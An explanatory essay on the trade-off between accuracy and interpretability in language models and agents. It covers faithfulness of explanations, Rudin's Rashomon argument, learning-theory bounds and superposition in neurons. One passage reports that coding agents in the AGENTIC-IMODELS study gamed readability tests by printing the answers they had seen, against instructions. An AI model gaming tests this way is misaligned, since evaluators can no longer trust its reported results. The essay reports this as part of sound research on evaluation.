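# Performance versus interpretability in instruction-tuned language models used as agents

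## What does it mean to understand a decision made by a language-model agent?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To produce sentences, software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Companies now place such models inside software systems that read insurance claims, medical notes, contracts and job applications and then act on them by, for example, looking up a record, filling in a form or approving a payment. The people affected by those actions, and the people who must sign off on them, want to know why the system acted as it did. What counts as an answer depends on how developers make the model and on the software they build around it.

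### How a model comes to follow instructions

The pieces of text are called tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. A neural network computes the probabilities. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the output. Models have from millions to more than a trillion weights, which start as random numbers and are adjusted during training.

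Pretraining is the longest stage. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text, and at each position the training program compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next, then shifts the weights slightly so that the right token would have been more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

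$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can draw on, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token is always there to check against. The product is a base model. It has picked up grammar, facts and styles of argument, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. A question may simply prompt it to produce more questions.

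In instruction tuning, developers collect requests paired with good responses and continue the base model's next-token training on this much smaller dataset, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities the base model already has, more than adding new ones. Developers usually include examples of how to use software tools at this stage too.

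In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$, the average score $R$ over texts $x$ that the model produces. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how to train on human preferences. People rank pairs or sets of responses, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then trains against the reward model, with a limit on how far each update may move it. Direct preference optimization takes less computation because it skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether the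 answer is right or the code passes its tests. With either kind of score, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training.

In their basic form, these rewards depend on what the model produced and put little direct pressure on how the network produced it. This matters to anyone who later wants to understand how the network arrived at its output.

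The Allen Institute for AI and partner universities released the data, code and intermediate versions of their Olmo 3 models along with the weights, which makes it possible to compare the sizes of the training stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for everything after the base model, a ratio of about 130 to 1. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model took about 47 days for the base model and 9 days for the rest, using up to 1,024 graphics processors. Anyone can download the released materials, but nobody can read from them the general rule by which the model answers a request, a condition called functional opacity.

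Many models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the working becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer. This often improves results on problems with several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without written working answered "sugar cube". A model that wrote out its working considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and correctly answered "coffee bean". Olmo 3 has a "Think" version that writes such working and an "Instruct" version that omits it to respond faster. Whether the working also explains the answer is a separate, empirical question.

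### From model to agent

A model on its own only produces text. Developers make it an agent by surrounding it with a program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of earlier steps. If the model responds with a request, in an agreed format, to use a tool such as a database search, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again with the longer prompt. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it. The agent's memory is typically just text or files that the harness stores and feeds back to the model, while the model's weights don't change.

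A language-model agent's decision is produced by the whole system, not by the model alone. Even with identical weights, a different search result or a record cut short by the harness can change the outcome. Here, "embedded agent" means an agent of this kind placed inside a larger software system. In decision theory, the term instead refers to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

### One crash claim, four questions

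Suppose an insurer uses a language-model agent to assess motor claims. A driver writes: "I was turning left across the main road. It was raining and I did not see the motorcycle until it hit my door. I am so sorry." The agent reads the statement, looks up the driver's policy, retrieves the traffic rule on turning across oncoming vehicles and sets the driver's share of the liability at 80 per cent. It notes briefly in the file that the driver failed to give way.

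The case is invented, but it resembles real systems. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that CLARA Analytics has begun selling what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. This is evidence that such products are on sale, but not of how well they work. In research, *AITP* (2026) presents a system that uses video of a crash to detect the accident, describe it and its likely causes, retrieve clauses of traffic law and then allocate responsibility.

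"Why 80 per cent?" sounds like one question. It is at least four.

An analyst might ask which words in the statement mattered, and score each one by its influence on the figure. The highest scores might go to "turning left", or to "I am so sorry", which would worry the insurer more. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that such scores identify the influential parts of the input but don't show what the model did with them.

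*Which concepts were used?* The model could represent the apology as politeness or as an admission of fault. The words are the same either way, but a claims lawyer would treat the two very differently. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that can recur across many contexts, like "poor visibility" or "admission of fault". They add that a network may also rely on concepts people have no word for.

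*What computation ran inside?* Even if the model does represent an admission of fault, it might reach 80 per cent in either of two ways. It might combine the admission with the traffic rule, or it might produce the number because statements phrased this way tended to appear with it in the training data. Both routes give the same answer on this claim but may differ on the next. Telling them apart means looking for a circuit, a small set of connected parts inside the network that carries out one identifiable task. The search is hard partly because networks store more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition.

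*Why did the agent take this series of steps?* The agent never opened the police report. Its search may also have returned a policy that lapsed in March, in which case its later steps were sensible but relied on the wrong document. Even a perfect explanation of how the model produced "80" from its last prompt would not explain these earlier steps.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) formalize the difference in *From Features to Actions*. A conventional predictor computes $y = f(x)$, one output from one input, and an explanation concerns that single mapping. For example, the model in *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers* (2022) only read accident reports and flagged those involving bodily injury. An agent instead produces a trajectory. From its current internal state $s_t$, it takes an action $a_t$, receives an observation $o_t$ and moves to the next state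 $s_{t+1}$, repeating this until it stops. Success or failure is judged over the whole sequence, much of which the harness usually logs. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) use such logs to distinguish what an agent treated as settled when it acted from what its evidence supported at that point. For example, the crash agent might proceed as though the policy covered the accident when no search result had shown that it did.

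A correct answer to one of these questions can be useless to someone asking another. The driver who wants to appeal may need to know that the policy had lapsed, while an engineer deciding whether to trust the agent with ten thousand more claims needs to know about the computation that produced the decision.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out how a model reaches its outputs. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* calls interpretability without context "a poorly defined concept", because what counts as relevant knowledge depends on the problem and the audience.

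There are two broad ways to understand a decision. A system is interpretable by design if its builders made it so that a person can directly read the parts or steps that produce the decision. A short decision tree is one example. Another might be a claims model that must first fill in a form (turning: yes; gave way: no; visibility: poor) and then compute liability from those entries alone. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a person or program produces afterward, for a model that was not built to be readable. Word-influence scores are post-hoc, and so is the crash agent's note if the harness requests it after the liability figure is fixed.

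In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be tested. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs some tokens more heavily than others. Some researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until other studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning.

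Such a test checks whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and it can be entirely unfaithful. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) illustrates this with two self-driving cars. The first enters a junction without the right of way because it perceives another car to be signalling a turn, and the two collide. The second behaves the same way but is trying to cause a collision, perhaps to stage an insurance fraud. Both cars explain that moving straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring them closer to their goal. This is a fair account of the first car's decision, but it is false for the second car, even though it is just as plausible.

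Judging how good an explanation looks cannot show whether it correctly reports what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their performance would rise, though every highlight misreports what the model relied on.

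This leaves indirect tests, each of which rests on an assumption. One that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature, and reported without judging its merits, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It looks weak, because Barez and colleagues observe that models with identical behaviour may run very different computations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something that researchers assess through proxies, which may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. That seems right for claims handling, where an insurer could reasonably accept an explanation method for rear-end collisions, if it is faithful enough there, and reject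 it for collisions at junctions.

Language models can explain themselves fluently, which raises a particular worry that their explanations may sound right without being faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences may work against faithful self-explanation. This is a conjecture about incentives, but the mechanism is easy to understand. The people who rank responses can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but not whether it matches what happened inside the network.

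### What makes a text task high-stakes

The stakes of a text task depend on how its output is used. A mistake in summarising the driver's statement wastes a few minutes if the crash agent is writing for a file that an adjuster will read anyway. If the agent sets the liability, the same mistake can cost the driver thousands, and the driver may never learn that a misread sentence was the reason. A text task is high-stakes when its result can seriously affect someone's health, money, liberty or legal position, and more so when the error is hard to notice or reverse. Agents raise the stakes of ordinary reading tasks because they act on what they read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

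In such tasks, a wrong explanation can itself cause harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction, whereas an obviously poor explanation might make the judge cautious.

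## Must a more accurate model be less transparent?

Many researchers assume that more accurate models are harder to understand. The best-known illustration of this belief is a chart from the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in 2017. The chart plots learning performance against explainability. Neural networks are high on performance and low on explainability, decision trees are the reverse, and other methods fall in between. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two qualities. They also called the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and is not based on measurements.

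*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, still describes more accurate models as generally less explainable. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of this trade-off contentious, which is a fairer description of the literature. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of data in mind.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She pointed out that the DARPA chart has no units on its axes and no dataset behind it, and asked whether it was fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She argued, mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages, incomes and numbers of past convictions, that simple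 models often do about as well as a black box. A black box is a model that people cannot follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

Rudin's most famous example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced an alternative with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar error rates. This result matters to the courts, but it is weak evidence about complicated models because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the owner published it.

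Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model to predict loan defaults from 23 facts about each borrower's credit history. The credit-scoring company FICO had released the data for a contest in which entrants were supposed to build a black-box model and then explain it. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for logistic regression, which in essence adds up weighted inputs, and 73.8 per cent for a readable additive model. Scores varied by about two percentage points from one test sample to another, so the ordering means little. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72 per cent.

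Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let her team correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions. These changes improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did, but a comparison on a fixed dataset would not measure that improvement.

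### Many good models for the same data

Why should a simple model do so well? Rudin's answer relies on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that a dataset often admits many different models with nearly the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that come close to the best one. The philosopher Sina Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, writes it as

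$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \hat{L}(h^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available models, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the data, $h^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that someone is willing to tolerate.

The models in this set can work very differently. On the credit data, scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the error of the boosted trees (a long series of small decision trees whose outputs add up) by 18 per cent, but raised the additive model's error by only 1 per cent. Both predict about equally well, so a model's accuracy doesn't show that it has found the one true reason why people default.

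*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses the Rashomon effect to argue that simple, accurate models exist. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance $r$ of it, where distance measures how differently two models behave. Any ball of radius $r$ inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, which is accurate because it belongs to the set. If four separate balls fit, there are at least four simple, accurate models. The assumption is reasonable for decision trees, because a shallow tree can often approximate a deep one.

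A large Rashomon set often comes from noise. Two borrowers may have identical records, yet one repays and the other defaults. No model given only the records can get both right, so the same limit on accuracy applies to every kind of model. Noise also makes models more likely to overfit, or learn chance patterns in their training data, and analysts respond by choosing simpler models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for spotting large Rashomon sets. If several very different algorithms perform alike, a simple model may well match them.

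### The case for a trade-off

Breiman believed in a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his 2001 view that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and suggests that Breiman saw a conflict because the only simple models he had in mind were linear formulas and the crude decision trees that 1980s computers could find.

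She concedes, however, that her argument depends on noise and that some problems have very little. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, even if it is hard to recognise, so a more powerful model can keep improving until it is nearly always right. She puts computer vision and language in this category and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both. This is the strongest argument for the other side, since these fields include many of the tasks for which people now want AI.

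Even on noisy problems, opaque models are sometimes more accurate than readable ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, where opaque combinations of models were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, though the difference in accuracy was limited.

### Readability as a restriction

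Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, showed how both sides of this question can be right. They left interpretability undefined and asked how requiring it, in whatever sense a person chooses, affects accuracy.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a learning algorithm may choose from. Someone judges each of them readable or not, and the readable ones form a smaller set $\mathcal{H}_I$ inside $\mathcal{H}$. The task is to give each case $x$ the right label $y$, for example "fraud" or "not fraud". A model's risk is its chance of being wrong on a new case:

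$$R(h) = \Pr[h(x) \neq y]$$

Nobody can observe the risk directly. The algorithm sees $m$ training examples and picks the model $\hat{h}$ that makes the fewest mistakes on them. The risk of that pick has two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Approximation error is the error that even the best model in the set would make. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model because the training examples were a limited and partly misleading sample.

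Restricting the choice to readable models can never reduce the approximation error. Every model in $\mathcal{H}_I$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$, so

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h)$$

The best model overall is therefore at least as accurate as the best readable one. The two can be equally accurate, and Rudin in effect claims that they nearly are for many tabular datasets.

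Estimation error usually moves the other way. Let $G$ be the largest gap, for any model in the set, between its error rate on the training examples and its true risk. The algorithm's pick does at least as well on the examples as the truly best model does. But the pick may be worse than it looks by up to $G$, and the best model may be better than it looks by up to $G$, so the estimation error is at most $2G$. A smaller set has fewer models that could fit the examples by luck, so its $G$ is no larger. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $G$ is at most of the order of

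$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set is. It is the largest number of examples for which the set contains a model to match every possible labelling. More data shrink the bound, and more flexibility raises it.

Restricting the search to readable models improves accuracy when it lowers the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error. Suppose an insurer wants to predict which motor claims will end in court. It can search all decision trees up to a very large size, or only trees with at most eight end points. In this invented example, the best large tree is wrong on 10 per cent of claims and the best small tree on 13 per cent. The estimation error, in percentage points, is $200/\sqrt{m}$ for the large set and $40/\sqrt{m}$ for the small one.

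| Training claims | Trees searched | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | All | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 400 | Small only | 13% | 2% | 15% |
| 40,000 | All | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 40,000 | Small only | 13% | 0.2% | 13.2% |

The readable model is clearly better with 400 claims, about equal with 2,800, and clearly worse with 40,000. If the best small tree trailed the best large one by half a point instead of three, the small trees would stay ahead until the insurer had about 102,000 claims. An insurer could run this comparison properly and find no trade-off, then find one five years later with the same software and more data.

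Real learning curves need not follow the square-root formula, which is only an upper limit. A tighter limit for the small set therefore does not guarantee that its actual error is lower. Dziugaite and colleagues add that when the large set's best model makes almost no mistakes, estimation error may shrink in proportion to $1/m$, which is much faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$. The unrestricted learner can then overtake the restricted one with less data. Rudin describes this situation for images and language, where the right answer can nearly always be found.

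### The cost of finding a readable model

A good readable model may exist but be hard to find. Suppose the insurer wants a rule of the form "investigate if A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of facts that must all hold, such as "at night, no witness, new policy". Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can learn such rules efficiently in every case unless RP and NP, two classes of computing problem that most experts believe are different, are the same.

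One way around this is to rewrite the same rule as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "at least one of these three facts is true". An algorithm can learn that version efficiently, but with 20 yes-or-no facts it has 64,000 possible conditions to choose from, and the result may be too long for anyone to follow. The algorithm may also need far more training examples. In this case, giving up readability makes learning faster but does not make the model more accurate.

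These are worst cases, and the search is often faster in practice. CORELS found its three rules for the Florida data in under a minute, and another algorithm found the credit tree with seven leaves in 8.1 seconds. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". They compared readable methods only with one another, so their study does not measure the gap to black boxes. Rudin adds that many organisations have no analysts who know how to build readable models.

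### Degrees of readability

Readability varies by degree and by reader, but dividing models into readable and unreadable makes the mathematics possible. A decision tree with seven end points is easier to follow than one with seventy, and a claims lawyer and a statistician may disagree about how readable each one is. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves out such disagreements and judges whole models, though someone may only want to understand a single prediction.

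Builders often treat readability as an adjustable setting. CORELS, for example, minimises the share of training mistakes plus $\lambda$ times the number of rules. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 means accepting a loss of up to one percentage point of training accuracy for each rule removed. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a system that predicts by taking a weighted average of known cases. A person can inspect those cases, which is easier when fewer of them carry substantial weight. Accuracy was best when the weight was spread over the equivalent of 11 to 29 per cent of the cases. Concentrating it further made inspection easier but reduced accuracy somewhat. Spreading it evenly over all the cases made the predictions both less accurate and harder to check, so over part of the range accuracy and readability improve together.

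Accuracy and transparency trade off only at the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which improving one means losing some of the other. A model short of the frontier can still improve in both.

### Agentic-imodels

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, in effect measured both axes of DARPA's chart. They began with 16 existing models, from linear formulas and trees to black boxes, and tested how well they predicted a numerical value in 65 datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 columns. They ranked all the models in the study by their error on each dataset, averaged each model's ranks, and scaled the averages so that 0 is best and 1 is worst.

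To measure readability, they wrote 200 tests of whether a language model could work out a fitted model's behaviour from its printed description alone. In one example, they generated data from the formula $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise and fitted a linear model, which printed as

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

They gave the printout to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked what the fitted model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97. In other tests, they asked which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given output. GPT-4o failed a question of this last kind about the linear model, although the formula contains everything needed to answer it. The score therefore depends on both the description and the reader's skill.

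The existing models showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and readability. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, had the best average rank for accuracy, 0.16, but GPT-4o passed only 17 per cent of the readability tests on it. The most readable models were ordinary linear regression, at 69 per cent, and a small decision tree, at 66 per cent, but their ranks were worse, between 0.60 and 0.82.

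Singh and colleagues then had AI coding agents invent new models. An agent edited a program, checked its accuracy and readability scores, and tried again, often for dozens of rounds. Nine runs produced 467 models, some of which went beyond the old frontier. One, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and a readability score of 71 per cent, so it predicted almost as well as TabPFN and was slightly more readable than linear regression. Another had a rank of 0.36 and a readability score of 80 per cent.

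Some of the agents cheated. They could see 43 of the tests while they worked, and despite instructions not to write the answers into their programs, several models printed those answers in their descriptions. These models scored well on the 43 tests but much worse on the other 157, which the agents had not seen. The scores above come from the unseen tests, so the cheating does not explain them.

In eight of the ten leading models that Singh and colleagues examined, the display is designed separately from the part that makes the predictions. HingeEBM prints a simplified slope for an input but uses a more exact predictor, so its printed equation is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to the model itself. The tests can catch a mismatch between the display and the predictor on the artificial data they use, but the accuracy scores come from real tables, where a simplified slope could mislead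 more. These models may therefore appear to avoid the trade-off partly because their summaries are better, not because the models are more transparent.

The general result held up when Singh and colleagues tested models from one run on 16 new tables, and when they changed the language model used as the reader. GPT-5.4, a newer reader, was a stricter test, and HingeEBM's score fell to 50 per cent. In a new run that used GPT-5.4 as the reader throughout, the most readable new model scored about 73 per cent, only a little above linear regression's 69. The new models also seem useful. Four AI data-analysis agents scored 8 to 73 per cent higher on 13 research questions with access to these models, though another language model did the grading.

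These results all concern a machine reader and small tables. GPT-5.4 passed almost none of the tests on the explainable boosting machine, which Billa and colleagues count as interpretable and people usually read as a set of graphs. A person might well find that model easier to read than HingeEBM. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their scores reflect what humans can understand.

### A fact about models or about current technique?

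The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, point out that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. They contrast this with fairness, where a theorem shows that a model generally cannot satisfy certain statistical definitions of fairness at the same time. The inequality from Dziugaite and colleagues does not prove that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, because it allows an interpretable model to be equally accurate.

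According to Fazelpour, there is a trade-off only if no readable model belongs to the Rashomon set. Which models count as readable depends partly on people's tools and knowledge. A trade-off that exists today may disappear when someone invents a better algorithm or a better way to read an existing one. As a small example, *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tables, designed to be interpretable, that beat older readable models on nearly every dataset tested and matched a leading black-box method on two of them.

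Grote and Buchholz add that a real trade-off requires a hard choice. They discuss AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them in the laboratory, so accuracy clearly comes first for that purpose. They also suggest that opaque models often make the first breakthrough and that researchers later learn to build simpler ones that do nearly as well. This is plausible, but they admit that nobody has yet done it for AlphaFold. Anyone deciding on a claim or a diagnosis this week has to choose from the models that exist now.

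A less accurate model does not always lead to less accurate decisions. Fazelpour argues for judging the whole process, including the people who use the model. An adjuster who can see why a model went wrong may overrule it at the right moment. The evidence for this is thin so far. Grote and Buchholz describe experiments in which people with readable models did not make better decisions or correct the models' mistakes, though most participants were not experts and had never used such a model.

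### From tables to language

The subset argument applies to language models because it holds for any set of models and any definition of "readable". The best readable language model cannot outperform the best language model overall, but it might match it. The rest of the case for readable models applies less well to language models.

The small trees had an advantage because data was scarce, but pretraining uses trillions of tokens. An insurer with 400 labelled claims looks more like the cases in the first rows of the table, but even there, a pretrained language model can already process text, so it may need few examples to do well.

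The Rashomon argument works only if every complicated model has a simple model close to it. Shallow trees can serve as the simple models for deep trees, but a network that can process any statement a driver might write has no obvious simple counterpart. A table of word counts would lose the difference between "I hit him" and "he hit me".

Rudin's distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems may be more useful, although language tasks can involve both. There is usually a definite answer to whether a driver's statement says the car was turning left, but two experienced adjusters may read the same file and disagree about whether the driver deserves 80 per cent of the blame. It could therefore make sense to use a large model to extract the facts and a small, readable one to weigh them. Only measurements on language models can show how much accuracy this would lose.

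Rudin takes a similar approach to images, describing networks that classify a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from the training photographs. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But Grote and Buchholz observe that "interpretable" no longer means simple here, since these are still deep neural networks. A person can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted, but not how the network judged the parts to be alike. A language model that fills in a form before it decides would have the same limitation. The lawyer could check every step from the form to the liability figure, but the step from "I am so sorry" to "admits fault: yes" would still take place inside the large network.

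## Why do capable language models and agents become hard to read?

Anyone who has a network's weights can follow, number by number, how it gets from "I am so sorry" to "admits fault: yes", but it is hard to say what the numbers represent. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, with support ranging from proofs to guesses. Secrecy is another reason, unrelated to the network itself.

### More concepts than neurons

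A neuron is a simple unit in a network, and its activation is the number it computes for a given input. Many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. A network would be fairly easy to read if each neuron stood for only one concept. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (the network's internal representations of concepts) than it has dimensions (the separate numbers that make up the layer's activations).

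Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea by storing three colours in two numbers. The same geometry works for three facts about a crash. Give each fact an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{apology} = (1, 0), \quad \text{rain} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \text{motorcycle} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

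The layer has two neurons and adds up the arrows for the facts in the statement. To read a fact back, a later part of the network multiplies each coordinate of the total by the matching coordinate of that fact's arrow, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Facts in the statement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Apology read back | Rain read back | Motorcycle read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
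| Apology | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Apology and rain | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three facts, so an analyst learns little from watching it alone. Someone who knows the arrows can still recover any single fact exactly, and any pair at half strength. With all three facts, the arrows cancel, and the layer has the same values as for a statement containing none of them. The method therefore works only if few features are present at once. That is plausible for language, since any one sentence involves a tiny fraction of the concepts a model represents.

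In general, the facts read back are

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where $x$ lists which features are present, the columns of $W$ are the arrows, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a small negative correction that removes weak false signals. For arrows that are spread out well, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a layer with $d$ neurons and $n$ features can almost always recover which features are present when their number is up to the order of $d/\log n$. A guarantee covering every possible combination allows only about $\sqrt{d}$. These are theorems about a simplified model in which each feature is either fully present or absent.

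How much a person can see in a model also depends on the tool they use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two rarely active features stored in a single number. A tool that can replace negative values with zero recovers both features almost perfectly, while any purely linear tool misses at least half of the variation in each. A simple tool can therefore overlook information that the network can use.

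Superposition is a less certain explanation for polysemantic neurons in real language models, and Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has as many neurons as features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with the features represented by arrows along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The arrows are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but each neuron still responds to both.

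### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model with a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and found that about 90 per cent of these sides had one main function. He argues that apparently arbitrary mixtures are often concepts that grew by small steps. For example,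 one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more formal tests on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A judge model given short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though this was an easy test because the alternatives were random text. They agree that some neurons are polysemantic.

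Part of the disagreement comes from looking at what activates a neuron instead of what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about password cracking and for one about the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the tool John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second, so it looks polysemantic only if judged by what activates it. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle superposition.

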